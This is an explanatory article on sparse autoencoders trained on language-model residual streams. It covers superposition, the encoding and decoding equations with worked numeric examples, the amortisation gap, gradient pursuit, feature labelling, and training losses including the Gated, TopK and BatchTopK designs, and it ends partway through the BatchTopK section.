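# Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream: encoding, decoding and the error term

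## What is the residual stream, and why describe its activations as features?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. An activation is a long list of numbers at one point in the model's computation, which people can't interpret directly. The autoencoder's encoder turns this list into a short list of active features, many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as legal language or the Golden Gate Bridge. Its decoder turns the short list back into an approximation of the original activation, and the difference between the two is the error term. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a network produce its behaviour. It is appealing because it might let people see what a model represents and change it during the computation.

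### A running sum

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower its cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens.

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with much the same structure (GPT-3 had 96). The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. This vector has a few hundred numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then adds another vector to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and each token has its own. After the last layer, a matrix converts the total into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores are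 then converted into probabilities.

A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between tokens: they take something from the stream of an earlier token and add it to the stream of the current one. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. It expands the vector into a wider set of units, the neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back down to the width of the stream. Researchers say that both parts "read from" the stream, meaning that they multiply it by a matrix of learned weights, and "write to" it, meaning that they add their output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this picture of the transformer, in which the stream does no processing and serves only as the channel between layers. Leaving aside a rescaling step at the entrance to each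 part, the activation after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is what attention added at layer $k$, and $m_k$ is what the MLP added.

No layer overwrites the sum. A vector that layer 3 adds is still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and heads do this. Even the embedding has a direct path to the output, which helps the model predict "Obama" after "Barack" without using any layer. As this would suggest, the stream changes gradually. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at neighbouring layers over 10 million tokens and found that they were more similar in larger models.

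### Why a single coordinate means little

The residual stream has no privileged basis, which means that what the model represents cannot depend on the axes used to store the vector. If we rotate everything the layers write to the stream, and adjust the weights with which they read from it to undo the rotation, every coordinate of every activation changes but the model's predictions stay exactly the same. There is therefore little reason to expect that we can interpret an activation by finding out what each coordinate responds to.

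Inside an MLP, by contrast, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives each axis a role of its own. But individual neurons are often still hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

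A toy case in the same study shows how training can favour neurons that respond to more than one kind of context. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common kinds of context, each followed by its own token. If the neuron comes on for only one kind, the model predicts perfectly there and gives three tokens equal probability the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it comes on for two kinds, the model always gives two tokens equal probability, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7.

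### Concepts as directions

Even if the axes carry no meaning, other directions might. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in activation space, meaning a particular pattern across all the coordinates. Projecting an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction should push the model's behaviour towards the concept. A classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is roughly the vector for "queen".

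Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept is represented in the activation as some multiple of a fixed vector. The concept can still be a complicated function of the text, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) points out. For example, working out whether a sentence is sarcastic may take a great deal of nonlinear computation, but the hypothesis concerns only how the result is represented. This format would be convenient for a transformer because every layer starts by multiplying the stream by a matrix, and a single row of a matrix can pick out a direction.

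Under the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, every activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions, while under the weak form only some concepts are represented this way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find support for the weak form: simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, adding a single direction can change behaviour in a targeted way, and sparse autoencoders recover directions that researchers can use for steering. The autoencoder evidence is weaker, because sparse autoencoders can only describe activations in terms of directions. The survey also lists counterexamples, such as concepts that a model spreads over several interacting subspaces, and treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. Even a direction that changes behaviour as expected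 may capture only part of how the model represents a concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may represent refusal in other places too.

### More directions than dimensions

A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, which seems too few for the concepts a model represents. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream. Superposition is the hypothesis that models store more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference between the concepts.

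A two-dimensional example shows how this could work. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours that have to share a plane, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) supplies arithmetic that fits this example. Three arrows of length 1, pointing from the centre of a clock face to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, represent red, green and blue. The angle between any two is 120 degrees. Projecting the stored vector onto a colour's arrow and counting any negative result as zero gives the reading for that colour.

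If only red is present, at strength 1, the projections are 1 for red and −½ for each of the others. Setting the negative values to zero gives the correct reading. If red and green are both present at strength 1, each reads ½ and blue reads zero, so the colours are correct but at half their true strength. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the stored vector is zero, the same as when no colour is present, so no method of reading could distinguish the two cases.

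The scheme works as long as the colours rarely appear together. If each appears independently on one token in a hundred, two or more coincide on only about three tokens in ten thousand. The scheme can fit far more concepts per dimension when there are many dimensions. Shi and colleagues collect results on how wide a layer must be when at most $k$ of $n$ concepts are active at once. A single linear readout needs a width that grows roughly as $k^2 \log n$, while a method that searches for the sparsest explanation needs only about $k \log(n/k)$. Because the width grows only with the logarithm of $n$, a layer can represent a very large number of concepts if $k$ stays small. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis, finding that a model can store and access exponentially many concepts when few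 are active on any input.

Having room to store concepts this way does not guarantee that a network will learn to do so. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial inputs into two numbers and then recover them. When the inputs were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the inputs were rarely active, it stored more than two, in directions that were no longer all perpendicular. A purely linear network never did this, however rarely the inputs were active, because it could not filter out small interference between them. The paper says it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

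Coordinates can each respond to several concepts without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two concepts on perpendicular directions that are rotated by 45 degrees. Both coordinates then respond to both concepts, but the concepts still don't overlap and no information is lost. Whether language models use superposition at all is now in dispute. One objection, in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, is that the angles between learned directions carry meaning, which a shortage of dimensions alone would not explain.

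### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

If both hypotheses are right, the task is to recover the directions that compose a large collection of activations, without knowing the directions or which of them were active when. This is called dictionary learning, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. A single activation provides perhaps 512 known numbers, but there are several thousand unknown strengths, one for each direction, so infinitely many combinations of strengths fit it. The problem becomes tractable only if we assume that nearly all the strengths are zero.

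The idea is much older than language models. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, used it to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to natural images. Their code had more elements than the image had effective dimensions. Because these elements overlapped, the sparsity requirement selected only those needed to represent a given image.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, building on work by Sharkey and colleagues. Yun and colleagues had already applied dictionary learning to the residual stream in 2021, using a slower iterative method. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. One of their features was active only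 on apostrophes, whereas the stream coordinate that best tracked apostrophes also carried other information. To score many features, they used a language model to describe each one, then measured how well the description predicted the feature's activity on new text. In the early layers, their features scored well above the raw coordinates and above directions from older statistical methods. The advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the final layer, though Cunningham and colleagues suspect this is partly because the scoring method ignores a feature's effect on the output.

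Bricken and colleagues published their own study soon afterwards. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They had tried several classical algorithms for dictionary learning and chose the autoencoder partly because it can handle that much data. They also wanted to avoid an algorithm so powerful that it might recover information the model itself cannot access. Finding the exact sparsest solution is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, and a transformer layer does not do it. An autoencoder has roughly the machinery of an MLP, so the model could plausibly extract whatever the autoencoder can. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves open whether the model uses what the autoencoder finds. Bricken and colleagues also took no position on whether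 models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

Papers often use "feature" both for a direction in the model and for a unit the autoencoder has learned, though some call the unit a "latent". It is safer to use "concept" for an idea that a person can name and "feature" for one learned unit of the autoencoder, because the two may not match.

### Why the residual stream

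An autoencoder can work on any activation in a model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, used the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because the stream is narrower than the MLP layer and so the autoencoder takes less compute to train and run. Another reason was that a model may build up a concept across several layers. An autoencoder on a single MLP would capture only part of such a concept, while the stream holds the sum of all the earlier contributions.

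The same property makes errors more damaging. Replacing the output of one MLP with an approximation leaves the rest of the sum unchanged, but replacing the residual stream replaces everything the model has computed so far for that token. When researchers do this at every token, the later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction and can't recover anything it missed.

Researchers judge a reconstruction by how the model's predictions change when it replaces the activation. Lawson and colleagues report how much the replacement raises the cross-entropy loss. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to compare entire predictions, so they used the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The two measures can give different results. If a replacement made the correct token more likely in one sentence and less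 likely in the next, the average loss could stay the same, but both changes would increase the KL divergence.

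## How does the encoder read an activation, and how does the decoder write it back?

Two short equations define a sparse autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues used this form, and Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, treat it as the baseline:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

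$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, into $f(x)$, a vector of $M$ feature activations. $M$ is the autoencoder's width and is usually much larger than $n$. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $M$ rows and $n$ columns, and each row is the encoder direction of one feature. Multiplying the matrix by a vector gives the dot product of that vector with every row. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so a feature activation is never negative.

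The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has the opposite shape, $n$ rows and $M$ columns, and its columns are the decoder directions $d_1, \dots, d_M$. Written out, the reconstruction is a weighted sum of them:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Most terms in this sum are zero. For example, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16,896 features on GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream, and only about 36 features were active on the average token. The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on average.

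The decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ has $n$ numbers. The encoder subtracts it from the activation and the decoder adds it back, so the features only have to represent how the activation differs from this fixed vector. If no feature is active, the reconstruction is $b_{\text{dec}}$. The encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ has one number for each feature. A negative encoder bias acts as a threshold. With a bias of −0.5, the feature is active only if the dot product exceeds 0.5.

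Some versions, including those of Templeton and colleagues and of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), don't subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ in the encoder. This doesn't change what the encoder can compute, because the first equation multiplies out to $W_{\text{enc}}x + (b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}b_{\text{dec}})$. The part in brackets is constant, so a single encoder bias can replace it.

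The length of the decoder directions is also a convention. Doubling $d_i$ and halving $f_i$ gives the same reconstruction, so the scale of feature activations depends on the length chosen. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give every decoder direction a length of 1. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and multiply each encoder output by the length of its decoder direction to make the numbers comparable.

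### A worked example

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the autoencoder has three features. The decoder directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, all of length 1. For simplicity, the encoder directions are the same three vectors. The encoder biases are −0.5, −1.2 and −1.0, and there is no decoder bias. The activation is $x = (2, 1)$.

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with $x$ | Encoder bias | Sum | Feature activation |
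|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The encoder's output is $f = (1.5, 0, 1.0)$, and the decoder adds up the two active directions:

$$\hat{x} = 1.5\,(1, 0) + 1.0\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.1, 0.8)$$

The error term is $(2, 1) - (2.1, 0.8) = (-0.1, 0.2)$. Its squared length is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The squared length of $x$ is 5, so the error's squared length is 1% of the activation's.

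Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a feature activation represents both whether the feature is present and how strongly. The encoder gets both from a single dot product, and the bias that sets the threshold for presence also distorts the strength. Feature 1, for example, had a dot product of 2.0 but an activation of 1.5. Some later designs use a different activation function to avoid this.

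### Why the two directions differ

When features overlap, an encoder that uses the same directions as the decoder can activate features that aren't present. For example, the activation $(1.2, 1.6)$ contains only $d_3$, at strength 2. Its dot products with the three directions are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. After adding the biases, the encoder gives 0.7, 0.4 and 1.0, so all three features are active.

Higher thresholds would fix this case, but the encoder would then miss features 1 and 2 when they were only weakly present. Another solution is to tilt feature 1's encoder direction to $(1, -0.75)$. This vector still has a dot product of 1 with $d_1$, but it is perpendicular to $d_3$, so feature 3 can no longer activate feature 1. The decoder direction should stay at $(1, 0)$, because that is what feature 1 contributes to an activation.

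The tilt gives the new encoder direction a dot product of −0.75 with $d_2$, so the encoder now underestimates feature 1 whenever feature 2 is present. No direction in a plane can be perpendicular to both $d_2$ and $d_3$. A real residual stream has far more dimensions, but it also has far more features that can interfere, and the best compromise depends on which ones tend to occur together.

Trained autoencoders seem to learn different directions for encoding and decoding a feature. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model. In comments published with their study, he reported a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder directions, or an angle of 60 degrees. In his explanation, the encoder learns the best direction for detecting a feature despite interference from similar ones, while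 the decoder approximates the feature's true direction regardless of interference.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, draw the same distinction and trace it to a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues, which showed that a direction that detects a signal well may also reflect things other than the signal. In the example, the −0.75 in $(1, -0.75)$ is there only to cancel out feature 3 and is not information about feature 1. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore use the decoder direction, rather than the encoder direction, to represent a feature.

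We use the encoder, including its bias and the ReLU, to find out whether a feature is active. We use the decoder direction to add a feature to an activation or remove it. Mixing them up gives wrong results even in two dimensions. Projecting $(1.2, 1.6)$ onto the decoder direction $d_1$ gives 1.2, although feature 1 is absent. Adding the encoder direction $(1, -0.75)$ to an activation would add feature 1 but also remove some of feature 2.

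### A one-step guess

Once the dictionary is fixed, finding the right feature activations for a given $x$ is a sparse coding problem. One common version is to choose the non-negative list $f$ that minimises

$$\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{dec}} f \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where the first term is the squared error and $\lambda$ sets how much the list has to pay for using features. The encoder doesn't solve this problem. It makes one guess, by multiplying by a matrix and applying a threshold, and never checks the guess against the activation.

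The activation $(2, 1)$ in the worked example is exactly $2d_1 + d_2$, and also exactly $1.25d_1 + 1.25d_3$. Both codes are better than the encoder's because they leave no error and still use only two features. The second has the smaller sum, 2.5 against 3, so it scores better under the formula when $\lambda$ is small. The encoder used the same two features as the second code but got the amounts wrong, because it computes each feature activation separately. It computes the reading for feature 3 without subtracting the part of $(2, 1)$ that $d_1$ already explains.

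The example also shows that we may be unable to tell which code is right. If the model had built $(2, 1)$ from concepts along $d_1$ and $d_2$, the formula would still select the other code. Sparse coding reliably recovers the true code only when different sparse codes produce different activations, and with three directions in a plane, they can produce the same one.

The encoder uses one learned function to map every activation to a code, instead of solving a new optimisation problem for each one. Statisticians call this amortised inference, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines a sparse autoencoder in these terms. The amortisation gap is how far the encoder's code falls short of the best code for an activation. It disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return the best code every time.

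O'Neill and colleagues proved that an encoder of the usual kind can't close the gap completely if there are $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, with $N$ larger than $M$, and at least two features can be active together. This is true even when the problem has a unique solution that other methods can find.

When an activation contains a single feature at strength 1, a perfect encoder must give 1 for that feature and zero or less for all the others before the ReLU. If an activation contains features 1 and 2 together, the number for feature 1 is the 1 it had on its own plus whatever feature 2 adds, because the step before the ReLU is linear. The total must still be 1, so feature 2 must add exactly zero. The same argument works for every pair. A table of these numbers, with one row for each of the $N$ single-feature activations, therefore has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so its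 rank is $N$. But the numbers are computed from vectors with only $M$ dimensions, so the rank can be at most $M$, which is a contradiction.

In two dimensions, a perfect encoder would need three directions, each perpendicular to two of the three decoder directions, and no such directions exist. The proof leaves out the biases, but O'Neill and colleagues say it extends to them.

This worst-case result shows that the encoder must get some sparse codes wrong, but not how many or by how much. O'Neill and colleagues note that, according to earlier theorems, a single-layer encoder usually identifies the active features if the codes come from a particular random distribution and the encoder starts close to the right weights. The size of the gap in practice therefore has to be measured by experiment. In their tests on artificial data, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three active at a time, they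 gave the encoders the true dictionary. An encoder with an extra hidden layer matched the true feature strengths nearly 10% better than the standard one, and a search that adjusted the code separately for each input did better still.

### Gradient pursuit

Since the decoder is just a dictionary, we can keep it, throw away the encoder, and search for a good code each time. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind tried this in a 2024 research note that appeared together with Conmy and Nanda's *Activation Steering with SAEs*. Finding the best code exactly is too slow, so Smith used an existing approximate method called gradient pursuit. It starts with every feature at zero and repeats four steps:

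1. Subtract the current reconstruction from the activation. At the start, the remainder is the whole activation.
2. Take the dot product of the remainder with every decoder direction, and add the feature with the largest one to the active set.
3. Change the strengths of all features in the active set, in proportion to their dot products with the remainder. If $r$ is the remainder and $v$ is the resulting change in the reconstruction, multiplying the change by $(v \cdot r)/(v \cdot v)$ shrinks the remainder as much as possible.
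4. Set any negative strength to zero.

The number of rounds limits how many features can be active. For the activation $(2, 1)$, $d_1$ and $d_3$ tie in the first round, each with a dot product of 2. If the method picks $d_1$ at strength 2, the remainder is $(0, 1)$, and the second round adds $d_2$ at strength 1 to reconstruct the activation perfectly. If it picks $d_3$ first, the remainder is $(0.8, -0.6)$, and the second round adds $d_1$ at strength 0.8. This leaves an error of $(0, -0.6)$, whose squared length of 0.36 is about seven times that of the encoder's one-step guess.

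Gradient pursuit can go wrong too, because it selects features one at a time and keeps each one. A related method, orthogonal matching pursuit, recalculates the best strengths exactly after each selection. In the unlucky case, it would have reached $1.25d_1 + 1.25d_3$, with no error. Smith chose gradient pursuit because the exact calculation runs poorly on the chips used for language models, while gradient pursuit needs little more than matrix multiplication.

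With the same number of active features, the search's reconstructions of real activations generally disrupted the model less than the encoder's did. Smith also compared the two methods on one arbitrarily chosen interpretable feature. They largely agreed when the feature was strongly active, but their weak activations were barely correlated. Smith didn't know whether weak activations were mostly noise or whether the methods were detecting something real in different ways. A single feature is limited evidence, but the result is a reason to be careful when interpreting weak activations.

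Smith mainly wanted to judge dictionaries separately from encoders. In a one-layer model, the best dictionary came from an autoencoder trained with about 99 active features per token. It beat dictionaries from sparser autoencoders even when the search could use only a few features.

A better search won't help much if the dictionary is wrong. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true directions. With the true dictionary, an iterative search recovered the concepts almost perfectly, including in combinations that were missing from the training data. With a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, replacing the encoder with the same search made little difference, because many decoder directions pointed the wrong way. This is compatible with Smith's result, because a search can reconstruct activations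 more accurately from a flawed dictionary without finding the true concepts. We can't run the same test on real language models because nobody knows their true directions.

### How a feature gets its label

Training gives each feature a direction but doesn't label it. Researchers usually label a feature by running a large amount of text through the model, collecting the passages on which the feature is most active, and looking for what they have in common. For example, Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of feature 31,164,353 in their largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, so they called it the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

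Nobody can explain millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models, as Cunningham and colleagues did. O'Neill and colleagues gave GPT-4o the ten tokens that most activated a feature, with their surrounding text, and the output tokens that the feature's decoder direction would make most and least likely. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of the feature. A second copy of GPT-4o then read the explanation and predicted which of at least ten new passages would activate the feature. The explanation's F1 score, which is at most 1, combines the share of predicted activations that were real with the share of real activations that were predicted.

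For 500 random features from O'Neill and colleagues' GPT-2 Small autoencoder, the median score was about 0.6. The median was 0.83 for an autoencoder with an extra hidden layer in its encoder. An iterative sparse coding method scored about 0.6, though they hadn't optimised it for data on this scale. The extra layer didn't make the features harder to describe, although Bricken and colleagues had been wary of more powerful methods. Still, a feature can be easy to describe without being one that the model uses, and O'Neill and colleagues say the higher score needs more investigation.

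A label based on a feature's strongest activations may not fit its weak ones. Templeton and colleagues checked this by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature from 0 (the bridge was irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identified the text). Strong activations scored highly, but weaker ones fitted the label less well and included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. Weak activations are also very common. On one reading of the published chart, the median text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge.

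Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. A feature's strength may represent the model's confidence, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas. The label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows up only at low strengths. The autoencoder may not separate features cleanly, and overlapping features may interfere with each other. Such interference occurs in the worked example, where $d_3$ alone gave feature 1 an activation of 0.7.

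They aren't very worried about the weakest activations, because the largest ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They also found that setting small activations to zero can make features more specific without adding much to the reconstruction error. This reasonably supports using the label "Golden Gate Bridge" for the feature at its strongest, but a slight activation on a new text isn't enough to conclude that the model is representing the bridge.

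The ratings also don't show how often the feature misses a mention of the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. As a basic check, they tried the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and in each language this feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

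To avoid relying on the strongest activations, Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users add tags such as "baseball". For each post they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and matched features to the tags that this share predicted best. Weak activations count as much as strong ones, so a feature that responds weakly to many unrelated things should match badly. But this method can only find concepts that someone has tagged.

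A feature's label can also fail when the feature is added at strengths above its normal range. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small Qwen model that activated most strongly on disclaimers about being an AI. When they added a large amount of its decoder direction, the model stopped giving disclaimers and, in the minority of answers that stayed fully coherent, took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher.

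## How are the encoder and decoder trained?

The encoder and decoder learn together from a large stock of activations, while the language model stays fixed. Nobody labels the activations or specifies which concepts to look for. A typical run has four steps:

1. Run text through the language model and record its activation at one layer for every token.
2. Rescale the activations to a standard size.
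3. Shuffle them and divide them into batches, usually of several thousand.
4. Encode and decode a batch, calculate a loss that measures how badly the autoencoder did, and adjust its weights and biases slightly to lower the loss. Repeat with the next batch.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) used modest training runs in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. They cut web text into sequences of at most 128 tokens and trained on a billion tokens in batches of 4,096 tokens, or about 244,000 updates.

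Rescaling allows the same settings to work across layers, even though the length of activations can differ by orders of magnitude between them. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a set of autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 3 models, divides all activations from a layer by one fixed number so that their average squared length is 1. After training, this number is built into the autoencoder's weights so users can feed in raw activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, instead rescales each activation separately to a length of 1. Every token then counts equally in the loss, whereas a single fixed divisor gives longer activations more influence.

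Shuffling matters because neighbouring tokens come from the same text. Without shuffling, a batch would cover only a few subjects, and each update would fit the autoencoder to those.

Both teams start each feature with a random decoder direction and give its encoder the same direction. The two directions then diverge during training, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### The loss

The standard loss has the same form as the sparse coding objective in the previous section, with one extra factor:

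$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

If the loss were only the squared error, the autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still be useless. For example, it could copy the activation by using two features for each coordinate of the residual stream, one for positive values and one for negative values. The second term, the L1 penalty, discourages this by increasing the loss as feature activations grow. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction.

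The loss penalizes the sum of feature activations as a substitute for the number of active features (L0), which would be more natural to penalize. Training works by finding which small changes to the weights would lower the loss, so it needs a penalty that responds to small changes. The sum does, while the number of active features usually stays exactly the same.

The penalty includes the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the decoder direction, because training could otherwise make the penalty arbitrarily small without turning off any features. For example, making a decoder direction 100 times longer and the feature activation 100 times smaller leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but it would cut a penalty on the activation alone by 99%. Bricken and colleagues avoided this by holding every decoder direction at length 1. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and included them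 in the penalty, as in the formula above.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has a side effect that we can calculate for a single feature. Suppose the activation is the feature's decoder direction, of length 1, at strength $a$, with no decoder bias. If the encoder outputs $f$, the loss is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f.$$

The derivative with respect to $f$ is $-2(a - f) + \lambda$. Setting it to zero gives

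$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

If $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$, the best allowed activation is zero. Otherwise the feature is active, but its activation is too low by $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $a = 2$, the correct activation of 2 has a loss of 2, while an activation of 1.5 has a loss of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. A ReLU encoder with a bias of −0.5 gives an activation of 1.5, as it did for feature 1 in the earlier worked example.

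Researchers call this effect shrinkage. In this simple case the shortfall is the same at every strength, so weak features lose a larger fraction of their strength. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature at strength 10 loses 5% and a feature at strength 1 loses half.

Shrinkage also appears in real autoencoders. In their study of gated autoencoders, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the reconstructions from standard autoencoders were systematically too short, and more so as $\lambda$ increased. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by keeping the decoder and the choice of active features fixed, then searching for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU autoencoders, these strengths tended to be higher than the encoder's.

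In Gao and colleagues' test, correcting the strengths afterwards closed only part of the gap between ReLU autoencoders and a newer design. A likely reason, given by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, is that the penalty also affects which encoder and decoder directions the autoencoder learns.

### Four ways to avoid it

Suppose the penalty were instead a fixed $\lambda$ for each active feature, whatever its strength. In the one-feature case, turning the feature on at its full strength would remove a squared error of $a^2$ and add a penalty of $\lambda$. The best choice would therefore be $f = a$ if $a^2$ is greater than $\lambda$, and zero otherwise, so an active feature would not be shrunk.

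This requires an activation function that jumps from zero to full strength at a threshold. The threshold is hard to train because moving it slightly changes nothing for an activation that isn't right at the jump. Its gradient, which training uses to adjust it, is therefore zero. The Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU designs deal with this differently.

**Gated.** Rajamanoharan and colleagues use one calculation to decide whether a feature is active and another to measure its strength:

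$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}$$

$$f(x) = \mathbf{1}[\pi(x) > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

$\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 where the condition in brackets holds and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The rows of $W_{\text{mag}}$ are rescaled copies of the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$, so the design needs only two extra numbers per feature.

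No gradient passes through the yes-or-no step, so the gate learns from two extra terms in the loss: an L1 penalty on the positive values of $\pi(x)$, and the squared error of a second reconstruction that uses those values as feature activations. Together they train the gate to be positive only for features that help reconstruct the activation. The L1 penalty still shrinks the gate's values, but this does little harm because the final output uses only their sign. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also treat the decoder as fixed in the second reconstruction, so that the shrunken values don't distort the decoder's directions.

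In tests on three language models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders removed the shrinkage and typically needed about half as many active features for a similar quality of reconstruction. In a blind comparison, people rated the features of gated and standard autoencoders about equally interpretable. The extra reconstruction adds 50% to the computation in each update, but total training time usually increases by less because much of it is spent producing or loading activations.

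**TopK.** Gao and colleagues drop the penalty altogether and keep only the $k$ largest encoder outputs for each token:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

The loss for a TopK autoencoder is just the squared error. It has no threshold to train, because the cutoff for each token is the $k$-th largest output. The gradient flows normally through the $k$ outputs that remain, and the other features get none. Researchers can set L0 directly by choosing $k$, instead of trying several values of $\lambda$ to find one that gives the sparsity they want.

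The drawback is that every token has exactly $k$ active features, however simple or complicated its activation is. Gao and colleagues say this is probably not ideal. They also found that the autoencoder specialises in the $k$ used in training. Allowing slightly more features afterwards improves the reconstruction, but allowing many more makes it substantially worse.

**BatchTopK.** Bussmann and colleagues apply the limit to a whole batch instead. With $n$ tokens in a batch, they keep the $nk$ largest outputs across all of them:

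$$F = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}} X + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

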